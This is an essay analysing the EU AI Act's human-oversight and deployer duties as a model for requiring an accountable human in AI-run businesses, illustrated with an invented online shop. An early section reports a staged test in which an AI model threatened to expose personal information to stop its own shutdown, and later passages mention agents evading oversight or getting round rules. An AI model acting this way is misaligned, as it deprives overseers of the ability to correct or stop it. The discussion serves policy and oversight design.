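# The EU AI Act's human oversight and deployer duties as a model for requiring an accountable human in AI-run businesses

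## AI-run businesses and the parts of the EU AI Act that concern them

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until 2028. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Among other duties, developers must design these systems so that humans can oversee them, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

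EU lawmakers settled most of this before AI agents came into wide use. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, with little human involvement between them, using tools such as email, payment or ordering systems. An AI-run business is one in which AI agents make and carry out the day-to-day commercial decisions, whoever owns it. Some people want a human behind every such business. An accountable-human mandate would require each one by law to have an identified natural person who can intervene in it and who answers for it. The Act's three duties are an obvious starting point for drafting such a mandate.

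### Why anyone would want a human behind the business

Early attempts to have AI run a shop went badly. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted stock to demand, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them, and finished the month at a loss. Later that year Anthropic tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO". Results improved considerably in its own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

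Better models can fix poor business decisions, so the argument for an accountable human concerns AI-run firms that are good at business. In an ordinary company, employees can object if, for example, a buyer dislikes a supplier's labour practices or a clerk thinks a contract looks odd. Without them, a firm that trades, hires and signs contracts can keep adjusting its conduct towards whatever target it started with. Each step may follow sensibly from the one before, but the firm may eventually do things that no owner, worker or customer wants, with nobody in a position to notice or stop it.

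The evidence for this is indirect. In a simulated company that Gardhouse and colleagues also describe, Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal and access to internal emails. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, reasoned that it could not pursue the goal while offline, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. It did this even though it had understood its goal. The test involved one agent in a staged setting, so applying the result to a whole firm drifting over months is an extrapolation.

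Hacker and Holweg (2026) share the worry but propose a different remedy, a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent, with authorisation for other tasks graded by risk. This would keep humans involved in particular decisions, whereas an accountable-human mandate would make a human answerable for the business as a whole.

An invented company, the example shop, helps show what either kind of rule would do. It is an online retailer whose AI agents choose the stock, set prices, write adverts and answer customers. The agents also sign contracts with suppliers, assign work to couriers, drop couriers they judge unsatisfactory, and score buyers who want to pay in instalments. The shop has three variants: an EU company with one human director, a company outside the EU that sells to customers inside it, and a company with no human involved day to day.

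### A product-safety law, sorted by risk

The Act borrows its method from EU product-safety law. Under that law, a maker checks its product against legal requirements before selling it and keeps documents to prove it did so. A national market surveillance authority can restrict the product or take it off the market. The Act therefore regulates AI systems, and it applies to the example shop only through the systems the shop uses or builds.

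The Act's requirements depend on the level of risk. Practices at the highest level are banned. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, lists nine of them, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems come next and are subject to most of the duties. Below them are systems with only transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. All other systems have no requirements specific to their risk level. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put these at 85% of AI systems, but the estimate dates from the drafting of the original proposal, well before agents were common, and is a poor guide to the share today.

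An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. First, it can be a product regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a toy or medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body. Second, it can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services such as credit.

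Both routes depend heavily on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works well enough for a single-purpose tool, but an agent that can do almost any office task is harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it has been unclear whether a provider could escape the high-risk category simply by describing its agent as something else.

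The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses would then count as part of its intended purpose. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising promotes the disclaimed uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. Even on the Commission's fairly strict reading, a provider can keep its system out of the high-risk category by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its materials. When a business buys an agent, the agent's legal status therefore depends largely on how the provider described it.

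However, under Article 25, a business that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. This would apply to a firm that buys an ordinary scheduling agent and uses it to rank job applicants.

### Who has which duties

Suppose the example shop rents its agents from a software company, which built them on a model from a large AI laboratory. The Act assigns each of them a role.

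The laboratory is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can do a wide range of tasks and that others can build into many different systems. Under the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. Model providers have their own duties, which grow if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The software company is the provider of an AI system. In general, a provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The shop is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority, for something other than personal, non-professional purposes. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built on another firm's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the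 system, with separate duties for each company. One company can also hold several roles. If the shop built agents for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer.

Of these roles, only the overseer has to be a human being. The European Commission's *Article 3* says a provider or deployer can be a "natural or legal person", and a legal person is typically a company. The authorised representative, whom a non-EU provider appoints in writing to hold its documents and deal with authorities, can also be a person or firm in the EU. Article 26(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires deployers to assign human oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence, training and authority", but only for high-risk systems.

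The Act applies to providers that place AI systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered, and also when people use a system's output in the EU. It can therefore still apply to the non-EU version of the shop. National market surveillance authorities do much of the supervising, while the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them.

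AI agents have no separate category in this scheme. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the existing definitions of systems and models sufficient to cover them, but describes its thinking as "only preliminary". The 2026 amendments added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but in a list of technology codes for the bodies that carry out outside assessments. Official work on agents is still at the stage of choosing topics. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Act's Advisory Forum met on 16 November 2026 and discussed AI agents and AI companions as possible streams of work.

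### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. In practice they depend on harmonised standards, the technical documents that set out how a provider can comply. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines for these in April and August 2025. The first, on quality management, came out only in October 2026.

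By then the EU had changed the dates through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The new timetable is as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose AI model providers |
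| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in Annex I products |

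The bans, the model duties and the transparency duties therefore already apply in December 2026. So does the AI literacy duty, which covers every provider and deployer whatever the level of risk. The Omnibus weakened this duty: companies must now take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI on their behalf, but the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the law no longer demands any specific outcome. The duty has little effect on an AI-run business with no staff in any case, because there is hardly anyone to train.

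The human oversight duties are among those that have not yet taken effect, so no deployer has had to appoint an overseer under Article 26 and there is no record of compliance to examine. When the duties begin in December 2027, the Act will exempt most high-risk systems already on the market, unless their design later changes significantly. The law firm Cooley reads this to mean that if one unit was lawfully on sale before that date, later units of the same type are also exempt, provided the design stays materially the same. Software companies often replace the models their agents run on, and whether such a replacement counts as a significant change of design could determine how many agents the oversight duties ever cover.

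### Five tests for a rule on accountable humans

A rule can mention human oversight and still leave an AI-run business with nobody in charge. Whether it does comes down to five questions, the five tests:

1. Coverage: does the rule apply to the business at all?
2. Named person: does it identify a particular human being?
3. Information: does that person learn what the business is doing?
4. Power to intervene: can that person stop or change it?
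5. Answerability: does someone face consequences if things go wrong?

Coverage is the first question because the Act attaches its oversight duties to a list of uses, and a business can hand every decision to agents without doing anything on that list. The worry about drift applies whether or not a company scores credit or sorts job applicants, so a rule with gaps in its coverage could miss the firms that prompted it.

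The need for a named person follows from the Act's definitions. If the responsible party can be a company, and agents make all the company's decisions, then an order addressed to the company goes to the agents. In the variant of the example shop where no human takes part, the customer-service agent might well answer a letter from the authorities.

Naming an accountable person achieves little if that person sees only a monthly profit figure. The shop's director might never learn that the agents had begun dropping couriers who refused night work. Gardhouse and colleagues also observe that model providers have more technical expertise, while system providers and deployers know more about the setting where the system is used. Somebody has to combine both kinds of knowledge for the overseer.

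A director needs power over a business's AI agents as well as knowledge of what they do. One who can read every message but cannot cancel an order or suspend an agent can only watch. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience of software suppliers pushing risk management onto their users, which can weaken it when those users lack practical control. EU policy already recognises the need for power in its voluntary code for providers of the most powerful models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment in the code under which a provider must define who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, and must give those people staff, money, information and computing power. The commitment applies inside the laboratory that makes the model and does not provide these resources to the director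 of a shop that uses it.

Answerability gives a person a reason to oversee the AI. Reading logs and halting a profitable agent both cost money, and a person who has nothing to lose by neglecting these tasks will often neglect them. The person held answerable must also have passed the two previous tests. Otherwise, an AI-run business could hire a human solely to take the blame.

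## What Articles 14 and 26 require of providers and deployers

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign people to oversee them and give those people what they need to do so. The two duties are linked through the instructions for use, where the provider explains what the system is for, how to use it properly and how to oversee it. An overseer's knowledge and powers therefore depend heavily on what the provider chose to write.

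### What a provider must build

The general standard in Article 14(1) requires the provider to design the system, with a suitable interface, so that people can oversee it effectively for as long as it is in use. The Act does not define "effectively". The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stands after the Digital Omnibus, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows no change to it.

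Under the second paragraph, oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Act defines to include interaction with other AI systems. A supplier's sales agent that persuades the example shop's buying agent to act outside its intended purpose could therefore count as such misuse. The listed risks do not include commercial losses, or a slow change in how a firm behaves unless that change harms somebody's health, safety or rights.

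Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. Providers can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the agent that assigns work to the shop's couriers, a built-in measure might be a screen that lists every courier the agent is about to drop, with the reasons. A measure for the deployer might be a rule requiring a manager to read the list each morning.

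The fourth paragraph sets out five things that the system must enable an overseer to do. Suppose that the courier agent is a high-risk system:

| Article 14(4) | The overseer must be able to | In the example shop |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that the agent has started to drop twice as many couriers as usual |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system | Remember that a well-written reason for dropping a courier may still be wrong |
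| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what a reliability score of 62 measures |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Reinstate a courier |
| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure | Stop the agent without stranding parcels that are already on the road |

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list, which gives providers some room to argue about what they must do. Point (b) is also rather weak because it concerns only awareness, and a provider might try to satisfy it with an on-screen warning. It is an empirical question whether knowing about automation bias helps people catch more errors. Point (e) is clearer for machines than for shops, because a halted factory robot is usually safe, while a halted shop may have taken customers' money for goods that nobody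 will now send.

Article 14(5) contains the article's strictest and narrowest rule. It applies only to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Under Article 12(3)(d), the system's logs must identify the people who verified the result. The Act does not require a record of who oversaw any other kind of high-risk system.

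### What a deployer must do

For an ordinary business, the first two paragraphs of Article 26 matter most. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the instructions. It must also assign oversight to competent, trained people and give them the necessary authority and support.

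The duty to assign overseers is the closest the Act comes to requiring an accountable human. Even the variant of the example shop with no human involved day to day would legally need a person to oversee any high-risk agent it ran. But the article does not specify who must choose that person. The shop's agents could hire a freelancer online, send over the instructions for use, and end the contract if the freelancer pressed the stop button too often. A regulator could reply that such a person lacks "authority", and would probably be right, but the Act does not define that word either. It also sets no minimum hours for overseers and no limit on how many systems one person may oversee.

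A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose. If the shop's courier ratings came only from city deliveries, they would be a poor basis for judging couriers in villages. Gardhouse and colleagues think this duty seems to require a single check at deployment, although they see some room for a more dynamic reading. An agent that keeps collecting new data would need repeated checks.

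Deployers must also monitor the system according to the instructions for use. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Ethnic discrimination by a courier agent could meet this definition, but a month of selling stock below cost would not.

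The deployer must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The example shop rents its agents, so the software company may hold some of the logs, and Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Six months is short for tracking gradual changes in a business. An overseer checking in December how the agent treated couriers in March might find that the logs had already been deleted.

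Deployers owe some duties to the people a system affects. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to the system. The shop's customers might therefore learn that an AI system had scored them for payment in instalments. Article 26 does not require the notice to identify the overseer, so a customer who wanted a human to review the score would not know whom to ask for.

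### Impact assessments and AI literacy

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This is a written account of how they will use the system, whom it may harm and what they will do if harm occurs. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that this leaves out many uses, including systems for managing employees, private education, commercial uses of biometrics and privately run critical infrastructure. The example shop would have to assess its scoring of instalment buyers if that counts as judging creditworthiness, but not the agent that drops couriers.

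The assessment must describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight in line with the instructions for use, and the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Private deployers rarely otherwise have to tell an authority about their oversight before anything has gone wrong. However, Article 27 does not require the deployer to name the overseer. Gardhouse and colleagues add that one-off or periodic assessments suit AI agents badly, because an agent's behaviour may change often enough to make the last assessment out of date.

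Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus weakened this duty, so they now only have to take measures that support AI literacy, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

This change should matter little for overseers of high-risk systems once Article 26 applies, because Article 26(2) separately requires them to have the necessary competence and training. It matters more for someone who loosely supervises a pricing agent that is not high-risk. Article 4 contains the Act's only training duty for that person, and an employer can now satisfy it with a course that teaches them very little.

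### Must deployers carry out the provider's oversight measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between Articles 14 and 26. In their view, a provider must design oversight measures and tell the deployer about them, but the deployer does not have to implement them. They argue that the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty as requiring only passive observation, and suspending use when a risk appears. The deployer's only remaining explicit oversight duty is to assign oversight to competent people.

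If they are right, the Act would be a poor model for requiring an accountable human. The software company could specify that a trained manager must approve every decision to drop a courier. The example shop could appoint a trained manager who approves nothing, and both companies would still have complied.

The text of the Act mostly supports the opposite reading. Article 14(3)(b) provides for some oversight measures to be implemented by the deployer. Article 13(3)(d) requires the provider to include the human oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take measures to ensure that it uses the system according to those instructions. A shop that ignored the approval rule would not be following them. When Gardhouse and colleagues discuss the duty to follow instructions, they cite Article 13(1), which concerns transparent design, and do not consider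 these three provisions together.

Article 26(3) also supports the stricter reading. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This lets the shop decide which manager approves the decisions and at what hours. The wording would be strange if the shop could decline to implement the measures altogether.

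The looser reading still has some merit. The Act defines instructions for use as "information" about matters such as the system's intended purpose and proper use, and some of that information describes the system without requiring any action. If the provider writes that a trained manager must approve each removal, it sets a condition for proper use that clearly binds the shop under Article 26(1). It is less clear that the shop is bound by a statement that the agent has an approval screen, which only describes a feature.

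Spain's AI supervisory agency takes the stricter view. In its guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) writes that the provider must supply the deployer with measures and that "The deployer must implement them." The guide is not legally binding. The European Commission may address the point in its planned guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, but the Court of Justice would make the final decision. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the guidelines were still to come in mid-2026.

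Gardhouse and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that deployers need not implement the measures, but their concern is partly justified. The deployer's duty is only as demanding as the instructions, which the provider writes for a customer who would rather not pay for much oversight. There is a limit to how little oversight the instructions can require, because people must be able to oversee the system effectively. How strict that limit is will depend on regulators.

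### Payments and contracts that an overseer cannot take back

The second objection from Gardhouse and colleagues concerns the list of five abilities. They argue that Article 14(4) assumes a person can follow what an AI system is doing in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, which can work faster than any human and may pass tasks to other agents.

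A system that ranks job applicants produces a list, and nothing happens to any applicant until somebody acts on it, so an overseer has time to read the list and discard it. When the example shop's buying agent pays a supplier at three in the morning, the output is the payment itself. The director who arrives at nine can press the stop button to prevent the next payment, but getting back the money already sent depends on the supplier or the bank. Similarly, the director can stop the agent from signing another contract, but will need the supplier's consent, a cancellation clause or some other legal ground to get out of one it has already signed.

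Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt the usual technical remedies. An automatic kill switch shuts the system down when certain events occur, so somebody must anticipate those events, which is hard when an agent works in new situations. A rollback returns the system to an earlier safe state, which may not exist once the agent has done something irreversible. Their objection to kill switches applies less directly to the stop button in Article 14(4)(e), which a person can press for any reason, but that person must first notice that something is wrong.

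Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is a researcher whose AI agent handles dozens of emails and appointments an hour. There is little point in having the agent if the researcher must approve every action, but if they look only at overall patterns, the harm may be done before a pattern becomes visible. They suggest that people exercise much of their control beforehand, by giving the agent rules, values and limits, and conditions under which it must stop and refer a matter to a human. Afterwards, the person inspects the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the rules.

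In the shop, such rules might cap what the buying agent can spend in a day, hold payments to new suppliers for 24 hours, and require the director's approval for any contract longer than three months. Each rule lets a person decide before the action becomes irreversible. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, including during rule-writing and inspection. The director may not think to write a rule about couriers who refuse night work, or may write one and then not read the logs that show the agent getting round it.

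Baum and colleagues argue that rules set in advance are consistent with Article 14, and parts of the Act support this. Article 14(3) ties oversight to the system's level of autonomy and context of use, and Recital 73 mentions built-in constraints that the system cannot override. But the overseer must still be able to intervene or stop the system while it is running, so rules set in advance can supplement that ability but not replace it. Baum and colleagues also present such rules and live intervention as complements.

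The Act could also be read more strictly, as barring providers from selling some agents for high-risk uses at all. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could produce agents that evade oversight. On their reading, a provider that cannot make its agent possible to oversee must change the agent or keep it out of high-risk uses. That would make Article 14 more demanding than Gardhouse and colleagues suggest, and it fits the article's wording, which requires providers to design for oversight and makes no exception for systems that are hard to oversee.

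### What the Spanish guide and the draft European standard add

Neither article gives much detail on what good day-to-day oversight involves. AESIA's guide, which grew out of a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI systems under supervision, is more concrete. It distinguishes between having a person validate each action before it takes effect and letting the system act on its own, with a person able to reverse the action later. AESIA usually recommends prior validation for high-risk systems because damage to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo.

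This would deal with the payment problem, since no payment would leave the shop until somebody had approved it, but it would also remove much of the reason for using an agent. In AESIA's two worked examples, a doctor validates an insulin pump's doses and a system proposes welfare payments to an official. Each of these proposals is worth a professional's attention. An online retailer's agents, however, might make thousands of small decisions a day, and AESIA accepts that approving every action is often impossible at high volumes.

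Whichever way of working the deployer chooses, AESIA wants a way to switch the system off immediately and a continuity plan so that the process can recover. The system should record what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. These records would be useful evidence in a dispute over whether a human had really overseen a decision, because a year of approvals without any changes would stand out.

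AESIA also suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs in a test environment to check whether overseers notice. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it and enter the right one. This goes well beyond the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 requires, because the deployer learns whether a particular overseer can do the job.

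Compliance will depend more on the European standard than on national guides. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal. The relevant draft was prEN 18229-1. The German engineering association VDE described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, with guidance on the measures deployers implement and the competence overseers need.

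That description is now out of date. The European standards bodies sent out a version of prEN 18229-1 for comment in May 2026. This version, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is subtitled "Logging", and human oversight has moved to a separate draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute published that draft as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

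The draft standard, prEN 18229-3, may not change much before publication. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as a temporary measure to speed up delayed AI standards, that a draft could skip the formal vote if this consultation round, known as the enquiry, had a positive outcome. They would then address comments in the next version. If they use this shortcut for prEN 18229-3, its critics will have to wait until then.

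The new draft addresses several of the difficulties with agents. Its table of contents, published by DIN, includes clauses on how quickly a person must be able to react, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on overseers who are overloaded or face conflicting demands. It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. The drafters have therefore accepted part of what Gardhouse and colleagues say about real-time control. Including retrospective review is also a risk for anyone who wants a firm human check, because a review after a contract is signed cannot prevent the signing.

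Other clauses cover testing for automation bias and separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. Others cover when providers may leave measures to deployers and how much risk may remain. But DIN describes the standard as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A shop that rents an agent would normally learn of the standard's contents only through the provider's instructions.

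A standard will not make oversight easy to inspect either. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* warns that checklists based on Article 14 would be simple to apply but might not reduce risks. A complete checklist would also be very hard to write, because there is no obvious limit to the details it could include, such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift they should work. It is also unclear how often to reassess an oversight process. An inspector could easily confirm that the example shop has a stop button and a trained overseer without knowing whether the overseer would ever press the button.

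### How the two articles score on the tests

Leaving coverage aside, the articles are strongest on the power to intervene. The provider must make it possible to override and stop the system, and the deployer must give the overseer authority. But this power extends only to the high-risk system. Suppose the shop's pricing agent cuts delivery fees, and the courier agent responds by giving each courier more parcels. The overseer of the courier agent can halt it, but Article 26 gives that person no authority over the prices that caused the problem.

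The Act leaves similar gaps in the information an overseer receives. An overseer should understand the system's limits, be able to interpret its outputs and notice when it behaves oddly. Providers may struggle to supply the information this requires because, as Gardhouse and colleagues observe, the Act does not make model providers disclose enough about their models to support close oversight of agents. The Act also does not require anyone to tell the overseer how the rest of the business is doing, or to pass the overseer's concerns on to the director.

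Article 26 partly meets the test of a named person. It requires the overseer to be human, which rules out a company or another AI agent. But the overseer need not be a director, or even an employee. The deployer also need not give the overseer's name to any authority, so an official who wanted to speak to the human in charge of the courier agent would have to ask the shop who that is.

Articles 14 and 26 are weakest on answerability. The duties in Article 26 belong to the deployer, which is usually a company, and the Act imposes no personal penalty on an overseer who neglects the job. A sole trader who is both deployer and overseer is an exception, and employment law or national company law may apply to others. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff, but the Act has no equivalent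 for deployers. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's rules should be morally answerable for what it does regardless of fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. But under Article 26, the director of the example shop could write all the rules, appoint a junior employee as overseer and never look at a log.

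## Which activities of an AI-run business the Act covers

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk AI systems, so the example shop needs an overseer only for its high-risk agents. In practice, these are the agents used for purposes listed in Annex III, because Annex I would matter to the shop mainly if it sold products with AI in them.

Annex III is a closed list. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 that only the specific uses within each area count. The Commission can add uses without new legislation, but Article 7, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, confines it to the existing eight areas, which do not include retail.

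A system's autonomy does not affect its classification either. The Commission writes in the draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so a provider cannot escape the category by adding a human reviewer. Likewise, the shop's pricing agent has the same classification whether a manager approves every price or no human has looked at the agent for a year.

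### The shop's eight activities

Of the eight things the shop's agents do, dropping couriers is the easiest to classify. Point 4(b) of Annex III covers AI systems for ending work-related contracts, and the European Commission applies it to freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. One of its examples is an online tutoring platform whose AI system suspends a self-employed tutor for a month if their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, and closes the account permanently if the low ratings continue. The shop's couriers are in much the same position. Point 4(b) also covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour, and the Commission counts declining tasks as behaviour. An agent that marked down couriers for refusing night work would therefore be high-risk even if it never dropped anyone.

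Assigning work is high-risk only if the agent chooses between couriers based on their behaviour or personal traits. Under the draft guidelines, punctuality, acceptance rates and customer ratings count, while nearness to the delivery address generally does not. The shop's agent uses courier ratings, so point 4(b) applies. The shop could keep this activity from being high-risk by giving each parcel to the nearest available courier.

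Credit scoring falls under point 5(b), which covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or give them a credit score. The Commission's examples include a system that supports decisions on consumer credit, which the shop offers when it lets people pay in instalments. The draft ties point 5(b) to essential services and excludes leisure and travel loans, so a provider might argue that instalments on a games console are no more essential than a holiday loan. But it would have to show that its system was only for non-essential credit, which would be difficult if the shop also sold fridges. Point 5(b) does not cover checking orders for payment fraud or scoring companies that buy on credit.

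Annex III does not mention choosing stock, setting retail prices, advertising goods or contracting with suppliers. The draft guidelines touch on some of these activities, but only to mark the limits of the employment category:

- A system that compares supplier tenders is not high-risk merely because a sole trader might submit one, as long as it judges the offer and not the person.
- A system can set prices for customers without being high-risk, provided that it does not influence working conditions such as pay. If the shop paid its couriers a share of each delivery fee, the agent that set the fee would also be setting their pay.
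- Adverts for trainers are outside Annex III, but adverts for courier vacancies that the agent targets at particular people fall under point 4(a), on recruitment.

Answering customers triggers the Article 50 duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* mentions AI agents alongside chatbots. *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives four conditions for the duty, including direct communication with a natural person. By that test, the duty could also apply to a buying agent that negotiates by email with a person at the supplier, though not to one that deals only with the supplier's AI agent.

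Article 50 can also apply to adverts. Gleiss Lutz's *AI transparency in advertising* predicts that the transparency duties will be significant for advertisers, who already use AI-generated product images, voice-overs and testimonials. Providers must make such output machine-detectable, and deployers must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines broadly enough to include realistic images of existing objects. The shop's customers would also learn that they were talking to a machine, but not whether a human was supervising it, and Article 50 does not require anyone to do so.

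| Activity | Classification | Overseer required? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing stock | Not in Annex III | No |
| Setting prices | Not in Annex III, unless prices affect workers' pay | No |
| Writing adverts for goods | Not in Annex III; Article 50 for some AI-generated content | No |
| Answering customers | Article 50 only | No |
| Signing supplier contracts | Not in Annex III; Article 50 if the agent negotiates with a human | No |
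| Assigning work to couriers | Point 4(b), if based on behaviour or traits | Yes |
| Dropping couriers | Point 4(b) | Yes |
| Scoring instalment buyers | Point 5(b) | Yes |

The Act requires an overseer for three of the shop's eight activities. The other five cover almost all of its core business: what it buys, from whom and on what terms, what prices it charges, and how it deals with customers. The shop could also easily reduce the three to zero. If it handed its parcels to a delivery company and accepted only card payments, only the other five activities would remain, and none of them is high-risk. It could then turn over millions of euros a year without the Act requiring a human to oversee it.

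By contrast, most of the main business of an AI-run recruitment agency or consumer lender is on the list. The Act's coverage therefore depends on a business's trade and hardly at all on how much of its work it has handed over to AI.

The other five activities are still subject to consumer and product-safety rules and to the Act's bans. The AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help service for the Act, says the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities are particularly relevant to AI agents. A sales agent that tricked customers into ruinous purchases could break the ban on manipulation. But the shop can comply with these bans without having anyone watch the agent.

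### Why the exemptions rarely help an AI-run business

A system can have a use on the Annex III list and still escape the high-risk category. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm because, for example, they do not materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions, which the European Commission illustrates in its draft:

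- **It performs a narrow procedural task**, such as arranging interview times.
- **It improves the result of work that a human has already completed**, such as a promotion report whose wording it tidies up.
- **It detects patterns in past decisions**, such as inconsistencies in hiring, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- **It performs a preparatory task**, such as compiling attendance records for managers who then make their own evaluations.

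Most of these conditions depend on a human making the decision. If agents make all of a shop's choices, there is no manager's report for a tool to tidy up and there are no past choices by a manager for it to audit. The Commission judges whether a task is preparatory partly by how close it is to the final human decision, which an AI-run shop may not have. That leaves narrow procedural tasks, such as converting delivery records into a standard format. Even for these, the Commission would refuse the exemption if the tool belonged to a larger system whose combined outputs materially influenced a high-risk decision.

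Profiling is another reason the shop's courier and credit agents would not be exempt. Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or economic situation. Courier ratings and credit scores both do this. The rule can apply to systems that look harmless. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses its exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

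The profiling rule applies only to uses already on the Annex III list. An advertising agent that studies shoppers' habits to predict who will buy running shoes is profiling them, and data protection law applies. But selling shoes is not a listed use, so the agent is not high-risk.

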